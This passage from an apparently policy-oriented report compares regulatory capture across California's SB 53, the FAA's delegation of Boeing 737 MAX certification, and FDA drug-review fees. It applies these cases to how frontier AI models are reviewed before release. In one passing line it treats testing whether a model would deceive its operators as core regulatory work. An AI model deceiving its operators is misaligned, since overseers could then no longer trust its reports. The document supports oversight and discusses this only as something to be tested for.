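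*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives a more hopeful view of the law's first year. It describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence while it is too early to know which rules work. In this description, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. The need for evidence is a good reason to start with disclosure. However, the description fits the working group's original plan better than the Act that Newsom signed, which gives no agency a routine power to inspect a developer or test its models.

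According to the study, California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks must be, which companies to cover, and how to sort incident reports by urgency. If the state accepts general descriptions now, companies will have little reason to be more specific later. Singer and colleagues want California to build its capacity for evaluation and assessment, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Some of that work has begun. In early September California passed a framework for independent organisations that can test frontier models before release, as Albergotti (2026) reported in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*. Illinois already requires outside audits.

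Three of the study's contributors joined AI companies or the state government after working on it, and the study discloses the moves. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's working group, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser to the study, is at OpenAI, and a third contributor works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports. Still, the state and the companies are hiring from the same few experts, which makes it harder to find people with no ties to the companies to check their frameworks.

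The laws' own sponsors don't think legislation will be enough. On 3 September, five legislators from New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier laboratories to agree immediately on how to pace the development of more powerful models. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they wrote that coordinated efforts of this kind were "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing" a catastrophe. They wanted the companies to negotiate the terms together and let third parties verify them, and stressed that this would not replace government action.

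The sponsors were therefore asking the companies to write another set of rules, this time without a state to enforce them. They did so because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond. But a company that can quietly change its own safety limits under SB 53 could also try to reinterpret a pacing agreement, so the demand for independent verification is the most important part of their proposal. The White House commitment that six companies signed later that month did not include a slowdown.

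## Aircraft certification: manufacturers' employees acting for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let companies check their own products for decades, and Anthropic's chief executive wants AI regulation to follow its example. The FAA makes the final decision on an airliner's design, but the manufacturer's employees do most of the checking. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification work on their own aircraft, according to figures in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

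Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA authorises a company to set up a unit of employees, called delegates here, who decide on the agency's behalf whether a design meets its rules. Boeing had about 1,500 delegates. *Organization Designation Authorization*, a guide by the law firm Adams and Reese, explains that their employer pays their salaries but they answer to the FAA while they do its work. The FAA then reviews the results and issues the type certificate, which approves the design. Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate.

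### How the industry helped to shape it

Under the previous system, the FAA appointed individual engineers as delegates, many of them company employees, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) widened the range of tasks companies could take on and made more companies eligible. Experienced manufacturers could now choose their own delegates, and at Boeing, managers stood between the delegates and the FAA's specialists. This spared the agency many routine questions. But an engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that delegates used to know "we'd lose our livelihood" if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check was gone.

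In 2012 Congress told the FAA to work with the industry on improving certification. The agency set up a committee co-chaired by Ali Bahrami, an FAA manager, and Christine Thompson, who worked on Boeing's ODA programme. The FAA followed the committee's recommendations by expanding ODA. Boeing, which benefited from delegation, therefore helped to lead the group that recommended more of it, although Congress had asked for industry involvement and the FAA had its own reasons to save staff time.

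In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, unions representing FAA engineers and inspectors objected that a company with a lot of money at stake would not always judge its own compliance correctly. They also thought later audits would probably miss unsafe features.

### MCAS and the shrinking part of the FAA

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. MCAS pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wings meet the air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down unnecessarily, and do it again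 after the pilots had corrected it.

Boeing first designed its MCAS software for high-speed manoeuvres. In March 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser further. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found no documented safety analysis of the software after this change. Boeing had assumed that high speed was the critical case. It also assumed that repeated activations were no worse than one, because pilots would correct the aircraft each time.

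The FAA was meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety. At first it kept the safety documents on MCAS, but later it passed them to Boeing's delegates. It had delegated 28 of the 737 MAX project's 87 certification tasks in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

FAA investigations had already found Boeing delegates representing the company's interests, and a settlement that took effect in January 2016 required the two most senior people in Boeing's ODA programme not to advocate for the company. But the FAA office that supervised Boeing had only 45 staff, about one for every 33 delegates. Twenty-four of the staff were engineers, who had to supervise the delegates and also check the work the FAA had not delegated. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that a staff shortage may have left too few FAA specialists on the project.

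### What the FAA did not learn

Boeing had a strong financial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required pilots of the previous 737 to train in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200 of the aircraft and had options on 191 more. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, whose Democratic staff wrote its report from company records and interviews, traced several decisions and omissions that kept the FAA from understanding the software:

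- In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. At least four delegates knew of the result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
- In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. They feared that calling it new would bring a "greater certification and training impact". A delegate agreed to the plan.
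- In March 2016, hours after managers approved the more powerful version, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.
- In June 2016, after a test flight, a delegate raised concerns about repeated activations and faulty sensor readings. Colleagues dismissed them, and the delegate did not take them to the FAA.

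Boeing said it did not have to share the documents that recorded the 10-second result, and the committee accepted that not every omission broke FAA rules. A delegate could check everything the rules required without the regulator ever learning of the most important test result.

Pressure from the company probably made delegates less willing to speak up. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the delegates who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing's procedures also required delegates to try to resolve problems inside the company first.

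The FAA also missed chances to catch problems. Boeing may have briefed some officials on MCAS, but its written descriptions were scattered across many documents, and the FAA accepted them in that form. The agency received only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis, too late to influence the design. The committee also found that the FAA's offices communicated poorly with one another and that its managers sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, including over lightning protection on the 787.

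### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain did not record that step in the maintenance log. The next day MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times before it crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

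The FAA ordered new instructions for pilots on 7 November but let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019 a faulty reading set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

Delegation did not cause the crashes by itself. Boeing chose to rely on one sensor, a repair firm had rebuilt the sensor on the Lion Air aircraft, and the FAA alone decided to let the MAX keep flying after the first crash. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. This is plausible because an engineer who saw the whole system would have had good reason to ask what would happen if its one sensor failed. A Boeing delegate had asked about this in 2015.

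### The reforms of 2020

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 changed how delegates are chosen and how they communicate with the regulator. Delegates whom manufacturers select from January 2022 onward need the FAA's approval, under the U.S. Code's *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members*. The FAA must also assign advisers to delegates who make findings of compliance. Neither the agency nor the company may forbid a delegate to talk to FAA staff, according to the U.S. Code's *49 U.S.C. § 44736*. The Act also prohibits interference with delegates' work. FAA policy already called for delegates to work without undue pressure when so many Boeing delegates reported such pressure, so the Act's effect will depend more on enforcement than on its wording.

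The Act's disclosure duties deal most directly with MCAS. For any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command, a manufacturer of large airliners must now tell the FAA how the system works and how it can fail, even if delegates are checking it. Boeing could no longer withhold a result like that of the 10-second test on the ground that no rule required disclosure.

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit came off a new Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The FAA limited production of the MAX to 38 a month and later sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged safety violations, including the blowout, according to AM 590 The Answer's *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. The blowout was a manufacturing failure, which the 2020 reforms of design approval did little to address. Boeing's delegates were not to blame for the final certificate, because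 the FAA had taken that job from them in 2019 and was issuing every MAX's airworthiness certificate itself. An official who checks a finished aircraft can easily miss a mistake hidden behind the interior panels.

### Boeing's authority now

Boeing has since regained the power to issue airworthiness certificates. The FAA had withdrawn it for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, because of production faults. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the agency let Boeing issue them for all aircraft of both types, after the agency's findings and Boeing's had been comparable for eight months. By then the FAA had also let MAX production rise to 47 a month.

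This was a sensible way to decide whether to restore a delegated power. It is weaker evidence of how Boeing will behave in future, because the company knew the FAA was comparing the results. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, argued that inspectors could now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*), and the panel failure supports his argument.

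The FAA has kept a larger role in approving designs. When it certified a smaller MAX in August 2026, it said it had "performed or directly reviewed significant work" on flight controls, safety assessments and how crews interact with the aircraft. The FAA did not give the share of tasks that delegates still handled. Across the industry, the agency still prefers to delegate to companies. NATA's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), a notice from an aviation trade association, reported that a new order would gradually replace individual designees with authorised organisations because organisations were more efficient to manage.

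### The case for delegation

The House committee attributed the FAA's weak oversight of Boeing to regulatory capture, but neither investigation recommended abolishing delegation, which most aviation regulators worldwide use. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the FAA is adequately involved. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines had one passenger death, with more than 10 million commercial flights a year.

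That record makes it hard to argue that delegation is reckless. But it also reflects better pilot training, air traffic control and maintenance, and many of the aircraft flying in those years were certified before ODA fully replaced the older arrangements in 2009. Both Boeing models that the House committee examined under ODA, the 787 and the 737 MAX, were grounded over safety problems.

Staffing is a stronger argument for delegation. If the FAA replaced Boeing's 1,500 delegates one for one, its Boeing office would need more than 30 times the staff it had in 2019. It could need far fewer people, since some delegated work is routine and full-time inspectors might do it faster. Even so, the FAA would have to recruit hundreds of specialists, many of them from the companies it regulates, and they would gradually lose touch with the newest designs. The FAA needed enough engineers to keep control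 of the few systems that could crash the aircraft, but the MCAS failure does not show that it needed to check everything.

### What carries over to AI

By aviation's standard, a regulator should delegate well-understood work and keep what is new or dangerous. Much of the testing of a frontier model falls into the second group. Northlight's staff could reasonably count the operations used to train Tern or run an established benchmark with fixed scoring. But the regulator should keep the kind of work that tests whether Tern could help a novice make a nerve agent or would deceive its operators, just as the FAA should have kept the assessment of MCAS.

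AI delegates would also have fewer standards to apply. The 10-second result was alarming because guidance already assumed a response within four seconds. Suppose Northlight finds that novices with Tern complete 10 per cent more of the steps towards a nerve agent. No settled standard determines whether that is a pass or a fail, so a delegate who approved Tern would be setting the standard as well as applying it. Even aviation's standards can become outdated. The Joint Authorities Technical Review questioned whether four seconds was still realistic in a cockpit full of alarms, and warned that, as systems grow more complex, following every rule does not necessarily make them safe.

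Aviation can correct such mistakes partly because investigators examine crashes in detail and publish what they find. AI has had far fewer serious failures, and companies control much of the evidence about them, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. A regulator therefore has no long safety record to help it judge whether a developer's own testers are reliable, and it might not hear about the testers' first serious mistake.

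Some of the lessons don't depend on such a record. Boeing changed MCAS after analysing it, and AI developers can likewise retrain a model or alter its safeguards after testing. An approval of Tern should therefore apply only to the version that was tested, and Northlight should have to report later changes and all alarming internal results, including those from voluntary tests. Its delegates should be able to call the regulator without asking a manager. Before trusting their results, the regulator could copy the FAA's trial with Boeing and have its own staff repeat some of the tests, preferably without telling Northlight in advance which ones.

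## Drug review: fees and deadlines negotiated with the industry

Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review each new drug, whereas aircraft manufacturers approve most of the work on their own products. But the drug industry influences how the agency pays for reviews and how long they take. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees and the FDA commits to deadlines for its decisions. The agency renegotiates the terms with the industry every five years, and Congress then decides whether to renew the Act.

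### Fees and deadlines

In the 2025 financial year, a company paid $4.3 million to submit an application with clinical data and just over $400,000 a year for an approved product, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists. The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress* shows that fees covered 77 per cent of the agency's spending on drug review that year, or $1.36 billion of $1.76 billion. The share has stayed between 74 and 78 per cent since 2021. Over the programme's first five years, the FDA spent a total of only $292 million in fees.

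Congress tried to stop fees from replacing public money. The FDA may use the fees only if it also spends a minimum amount of public money on drug review, based on its 1997 spending and adjusted for inflation. In 2025 the minimum was $288 million, and the agency spent $399 million of public money. It could have cut that to the minimum and used fees to cover about 84 per cent of the same total spending on drug review. The rule limits how far Congress can cut public funding, but it does not stop the agency from becoming more dependent on fees.

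In return, the FDA aims to decide on 90 per cent of standard applications for new active ingredients within ten months. For priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement in treatment, the target is six months. Both periods start after a 60-day check that the application is complete, so companies wait about twelve months for a standard decision and eight for a priority one. According to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, the agency met the deadline for 38 of 40 priority applications from the 2024 financial year, and for 27 of the 29 standard ones that had come due.

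The FDA can meet these deadlines by either approving or refusing an application. It approved 76 per cent of that year's priority applications and 68 per cent of the standard ones in the first round of review, according to preliminary figures. If the agency misses a deadline, the company still cannot sell the drug. Under OpenAI's June plan, an AI developer would be free to release its model after a missed deadline, so a short deadline would be much more valuable to it than to a drug company.

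### The rules for renegotiating the terms

The FDA and the industry write the terms into a "commitment letter", which accompanies the bill that renews the fees. Section 379h-2 of the U.S. Code's *Reauthorization; reporting requirements* lets only the industry negotiate, but it sets out several ways for others to see and influence the talks:

1. Before the talks begin, the FDA must hold a public meeting, take written comments for 30 days and publish them.
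2. During the talks, it must meet patient and consumer groups at least once a month.
3. It must publish minutes of every negotiating session within 30 days. They must describe each side's substantive proposals, any significant disagreements and how the two sides resolved them.
4. After the talks, it must publish the draft terms, hold another public meeting, take comments for 30 days and revise the draft "as necessary".
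5. It must send the result to Congress by 15 January 2027, with a summary of the comments and of any changes it made because of them.
6. The power to collect fees expires on 30 September 2027 unless Congress renews it.

Congress tightened the third rule in December 2022. Until then, the FDA could wait until the talks had ended to publish the minutes, as long as it did so before presenting its recommendations to Congress. Outsiders can now read about a proposal while there is still time to object.

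### The renewal due in 2027

The latest round opened with a public meeting on 14 July 2025. Soon afterwards, the consumer group Public Citizen asked for "full and equal participation" in the negotiations in its *Comments to the FDA about the Eighth Reauthorization*. The FDA kept the negotiations closed to non-industry groups. At the first meeting of the steering committee in November, 11 officials met 16 industry representatives, including employees of Pfizer, Eli Lilly and Amgen, according to the FDA's minutes (2025).

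Patient and consumer groups had far fewer meetings with FDA than industry did. FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page, named after the Act's initials and its eighth version, lists 57 sessions with industry between 4 November and 8 January. The agency held three consultations with the other groups in roughly the same period. Many of the industry sessions were small subgroup meetings on technical matters, so the numbers exaggerate the difference in influence. But a group that meets officials once a month cannot respond to each change in a text that the negotiators revise several times a week.

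At the first consultation, some participants asked why they could not join the industry talks, since nobody discussed trade secrets there. The FDA answered that the separation followed the statute and legal interpretations of it (FDA, 2025). Participants also said they could not give useful advice without knowing what the FDA and the industry wanted. Officials promised to share those priorities through the minutes but said they would not disclose some details while the talks continued.

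The minutes do let outsiders trace where some terms came from, which is not possible with the White House framework. For example, the draft would halve the application fee for companies that include data from an early-stage trial begun in the United States. The November minutes show that the FDA proposed fee incentives of this kind, in line with the Trump administration's "America First" policy. Without the minutes, a reader might have assumed that drug companies had asked for the discount.

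But the minutes can lack detail. In one passage, the FDA recorded that industry proposed a revision to the draft and that officials agreed, but not which words changed. The trade associations review draft minutes before publication, and at the first meeting they asked for more time to do so. Their review can correct mistakes, but the patient groups, who rely on the minutes most, have no equivalent chance to ask for more detail.

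On 20 April 2026 officials gave the groups an overview of the proposed agreement. According to the FDA (2026), several participants objected that it measured the speed and efficiency of reviews but not whether the fees were producing safer drugs. They also criticised a plan for twice-yearly meetings with industry about Sentinel, the FDA's system for monitoring drugs already in use, because the meetings would exclude independent researchers. The negotiations ended on 15 May, according to American Action Forum's *PDUFA VIII*, so the groups had less than four weeks to change the text.

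Five days later, the groups asked whether officials would publish the proposed changes to the law as well as the commitment letter. The FDA (2026) agreed only to consider doing so, since it would depart from past practice. The request matters because the letter omits the new fee rules, which Congress would have to enact separately.

The draft letter, which the FDA published in August, keeps the deadlines for new drugs unchanged, RAPS reported. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes new meetings at which companies and officials could discuss problems at drug factories. If an inspection found faults, the agency could extend its deadline once, by three months, while the company responded. An outside firm would also study why some applications fail in the first round. The summary lists no measure of patients' health of the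 kind the groups had requested.

Officials and industry negotiators were due to present the terms together at the public meeting on 16 September, according to the agenda (FDA, *Public Meeting on the Recommendations for Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, 2026). By then both sides had a reason to defend the text. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group that called itself "a lead industry negotiator", had endorsed it in August (BIO, 2026). Comments closed in October, and any revisions the FDA sends to Congress in January will show how much the public could still change.

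Congress has the final say, but it would find the terms hard to reject. At the end of the 2025 financial year, the FDA held enough fee money in reserve for about 11.5 weeks of operations. If its power to collect fees lapsed and such a reserve ran out, the agency would struggle to pay many of its reviewers, and patients would wait longer for new drugs. BioCentury's *As PDUFA VIII talks begin, FDA wants 'America First' on the table* (2025) predicted that politicians would use the must-pass bill as a bargaining chip. Congress has to review the programme every five years, when the power to collect fees expires, but holding out for better terms risks a lapse. An FDA official expects Congress to renew the fees despite November's midterm elections, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*.

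### How much faster reviews became

Review times fell sharply after 1992. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* cites a drop from an average of 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) puts the average at more than 29 months in 1992 and today's medians at 12 months for standard drugs and eight for priority drugs. It also says that about 70 per cent of new medicines now reach the United States first, whereas 70 per cent used to reach other countries first.

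The Chamber is lobbying for renewal, and it compares an average with a median, which a few very slow reviews would affect much less. But the fall in review times is too large for that difference to explain. The deadlines and the extra staff that the fees paid for arrived together, so it is harder to tell how much each contributed. If the staff accounted for most of the fall, Congress could have achieved much of the same speed with public money and no negotiated deadlines.

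### Drugs approved just before the deadline

In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn of Harvard published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on whether the deadlines had made drugs less safe. They compared approval times before and after the Act, using data on all new active ingredients that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). Once the deadlines were in place, approvals bunched up shortly before them.

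Of the 97 drugs in the study that the FDA had approved since 1993 in the last two months before a deadline, 14 per cent later showed serious safety problems, compared with 3 per cent of the 216 others, according to the trade magazine MM+M. The In Vivo Blog (2008) reported that drugs approved near a deadline had 5.5 times the risk of withdrawal and 4.4 times the risk of a "black box" warning, the strongest that a drug's label can carry.

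FDA economists and officials disputed the data. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of the agency's drug centre, said the FDA's own numbers were "considerably different". According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, he also said that the FDA approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. In the study, only 97 of 313 drugs were approved in that period, so the two sides must have classified approvals differently.

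The percentages represent about 14 drugs in one group and six or seven in the other. If just a few of the troubled drugs were in the wrong group, correcting those errors could shrink the difference considerably.

In July the researchers acknowledged mistakes the FDA had found, but said the agency's records also contained errors and stood by their conclusion. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, by their corrected count, 15 per cent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe safety problems. The correction barely changed the rate in this group, though the size of the effect also depends on the rate among the other drugs.

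Another possible explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review and are also more likely to cause harm. Reviewers would then approve more risky drugs near the deadline even if the deadline did not affect their judgement. The bunching shows that deadlines changed when officials made decisions, but it does not prove that deadlines made those decisions worse.

Later research makes the link between deadlines and safety problems more credible. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010*, Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs for a median of almost 12 years. Drugs approved near the deadline had about 1.9 times the rate of later safety events. Drugs reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer events, so fast reviews are not necessarily careless. This pattern is consistent with a last-minute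 rush, but also with easy cases finishing early.

Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied surges in approvals unrelated to the Act. Regulators in several countries approved more drugs in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays, and these drugs were associated with more harmful side effects. How hard a drug is to review is unlikely to depend on the date of a holiday, so this is better evidence that rushing itself does harm. The finding also suggests that abolishing the official deadlines would not fully solve the problem.

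Carpenter and his co-authors recommended "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines", according to Psychiatric Times. That advice applies even more strongly to CAISI. If Congress gave CAISI a 30-day deadline for reviewing models before giving it enough testers, Congress would be copying the deadlines, which are the part of the drug programme with the weaker safety record.

### Pace, funding and single approvals

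These studies concern the pace of review, which affects every company's drugs, and none of them shows that a company used its fees to buy an approval. The fee system makes that difficult. A company owes the application fee when it submits the drug, whatever the FDA later decides. The agency pools the money and sets its overall revenue target in advance, so approving one more product does little for its budget. The negotiators also cannot change the legal standard for approval, because the FDA treats that part of the law as outside the talks.

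Influence over the pace of reviews can still affect individual decisions. A reviewer with two weeks left may accept an explanation she would have checked with two months left, even though nobody has asked her to favour the company. Frequent contact may have a similar effect. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* (2023), an article on reforming the FDA, found that the fee laws had made relations between the agency and the industry more cooperative. Public Citizen wants the scientists who do the final review to be separate from the staff who advise companies on their applications. Unlike changing the deadlines, this would address favouritism in individual cases.

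Negotiations over review speed would be harder to separate from individual approvals in AI. Drug companies paid annual fees on 2,781 products in 2025, so a negotiator can rarely predict which drug a new deadline will help. A handful of developers release most frontier models, and each knows roughly when its next one will be ready. If Northlight helped to negotiate a shorter review a month before it submitted Tern, it would in effect be negotiating the review of Tern.

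## Whether helping to design a gate gives a company undue influence

A developer that helps to write the review of its own next model has an obvious motive to make the review easy. But a motive does not establish capture. Carpenter and Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, expect anyone who alleges capture to provide three things:

1. An account of the public interest that others could challenge and prove wrong.
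2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Deliberate action by the industry that was effective enough to explain a good part of the shift.

They accept that this standard will miss some real cases, but they think false diagnoses are more common. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney told a railroad president that the new federal regulator could be "of great use to the railroads". Scholars have often cited the letter as evidence of capture, although it shows only what Olney expected.

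*Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* examined 41 FDA regulations and guidance documents and found that interest groups that had missed their goals were more likely to call the process captured, even when everyone used the same definition of capture.

### The evidence in each case

Evidence that companies caused a change is good in some cases and almost absent in others:

| Case | What companies sought | What the rule became | Evidence that they caused it |
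|---|---|---|---|
| US order, June 2026 | Government access for 14 days instead of 90 | Up to 30 days | Moderate. Anonymous sources describe the requests, and David Sacks argued for a shorter review |
| US framework, August 2026 | Unknown, though Nvidia campaigns for open models | Reportedly exempts open models | Weak. Only the timing of Nvidia's meetings points to it |
| EU code of practice | Other forms of scrutiny in place of outside evaluation | Outside evaluation before release, with two exceptions | Moderate. Written comments match some changes, but other requests failed |
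| California's SB 53 | Lighter duties | No audits, and a maximum penalty of $1 million instead of $10 million | Strong for the opponents as a group. Legislative staff wrote that the changes addressed their concerns |
| New York's RAISE Act | A weaker bill | No ban on unreasonably risky releases, and much lower penalties | Moderate. A press account credits industry pressure, but the governor gave her own reasons |
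| FINRA's board | An industry majority | Undecided | None yet |
| Boeing 737 MAX | No mention of MCAS in the pilots' manual | The FAA agreed | Strong. Boeing asked, and the officials who agreed did not know about the redesign |
| Drug review fees | Terms negotiated with the FDA | A draft that keeps the deadlines and adds a fee discount | Mixed. The minutes show that the FDA proposed fee incentives of this kind |

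The test also depends on the public interest, which is harder to define than cause. Carpenter, writing on the economics site ProMarket, suggests using the intent of the statutes that Congress has passed. This works fairly well in Europe, where members of parliament could compare the draft code with the AI Act they had negotiated. It does not work for the White House framework, which is not based on a statute. It is also little help with SB 53, because the lobbying changed the statute itself.

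Nobody has published an estimate of how long a proper test takes, so it is unclear whether the June order's cut to 30 days hurt the public. It did if a test takes 60 days, but not if it takes 20. The Next Web described the change as one from a mandatory review to a voluntary one, which would be much more serious. But the leaked May draft already ruled out a mandatory licence, and no binding version has become public.

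Among the AI cases, SB 53 comes closest to capture because legislators, to satisfy opponents, dropped the audits that would have checked companies' claims. Opponents could answer that requiring audits was premature because auditors had no agreed standards to apply. That argument is reasonable, but the audits were not due until 2030, and the lack of standards does not explain why legislators also cut the maximum penalty by 90%.

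Even if this was capture, it was probably what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, in which industry influence reduces a rule's benefits but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. They call capture corrosive when it loosens rules, unlike the older kind that keeps out competitors. In one of their examples, federal banking agencies used preemption to stop states from applying their mortgage laws to national banks in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. OpenAI's preemption clause could have a similar effect if California lost its law years before federal evaluations began.

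A company can also have undue influence without regulatory capture. If private comments from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google changed the White House framework, their influence would be undue even if the change improved the framework, because outsiders could not examine the reasons for the change.

### How AI companies influence policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts about how companies try to shape policy in their favour. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, mostly with people at American universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Two interviewees were current or former congressional staff, and four interviews were with people at European or British organisations. The researchers did not approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose models.

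Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems and solutions officials consider. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in ten and control of information in nine. Only four experts considered donations and gifts an important channel at the time.

Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that rules would be too weak or absent. Only three discussed Stigler's concern, that companies use regulation against competitors, and one of them thought that legal barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars.

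One interviewee thought that agenda-setting, before anyone has drafted a law, might be the most important stage because the first framing fixes what the law looks like. A company that helps design a release review from the beginning is present at that stage, while groups that comment on a finished draft have to argue within its terms.

The study measured how often experts mentioned a channel, not how well it works. The interviewers showed the experts a list of possible mechanisms, so some may have mentioned ones they would not have thought of themselves. The sample was not random, and the researchers deliberately left out ways in which industry influence might benefit the public. The interviews took place more than two years before the June order, when the United States had no frontier-model rules to enforce.

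*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader idea of capture. It describes 27 mechanisms and counts 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 75 of which came from Reuters. The most common categories were influence over public debate and evasion of existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. A company that breaks a copyright law has not captured it in Carpenter and Moss's sense, so the total does not measure how much capture there is, and the researchers do not claim it does.

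They also write that the European code grew weaker during drafting until its protections for human rights were optional. That describes the third draft, but the final code again requires companies to look for risks to fundamental rights.

### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the watchdog group POGO. That $7.5 million is three-quarters of CAISI's annual budget. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Earlier in the year, six companies together employed 307 lobbyists, about one for every two members of Congress (Fortune, 2026).

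The totals cover everything the companies lobby about, including data centres and chip exports. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million between April and June lobbying on subjects that included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. Its lobbyists met officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June despite the spending.

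AI companies and their investors also paid for election campaigns through super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. These groups spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Of the two main networks, Leading the Future wants light regulation and a federal law that overrides state laws, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

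*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), which uses a different tracker, puts campaign spending at $72.3 million by 6 November. Groups favouring AI safety or populist causes spent $44.4 million of that, and the side that opposes heavy regulation spent $27.9 million. A nonprofit director was therefore wrong about the campaigns in telling POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But money for stricter rules can also come from companies, and Public First's success would help Anthropic get the rules it has proposed.

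Neither side's spending clearly achieved what it wanted. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, in a New York primary, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. Most of the Republicans backed by either network lost in November, and Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that well-funded groups favouring faster AI development had struggled to turn money into victories. The spending could still deter legislators who don't want to become the next target, though nobody has shown that it changed a vote on a release gate.

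### What an interested adviser can credibly say

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rapid innovation, gaps in officials' knowledge and the concentration of resources make capture more likely in AI. Officials need expertise, and the companies that supply it care how officials use it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled an adviser in that position, who knows something the decision-maker does not, can say anything without penalty, and wants a somewhat different decision. They proved that the adviser will reveal only a range in which the truth lies.

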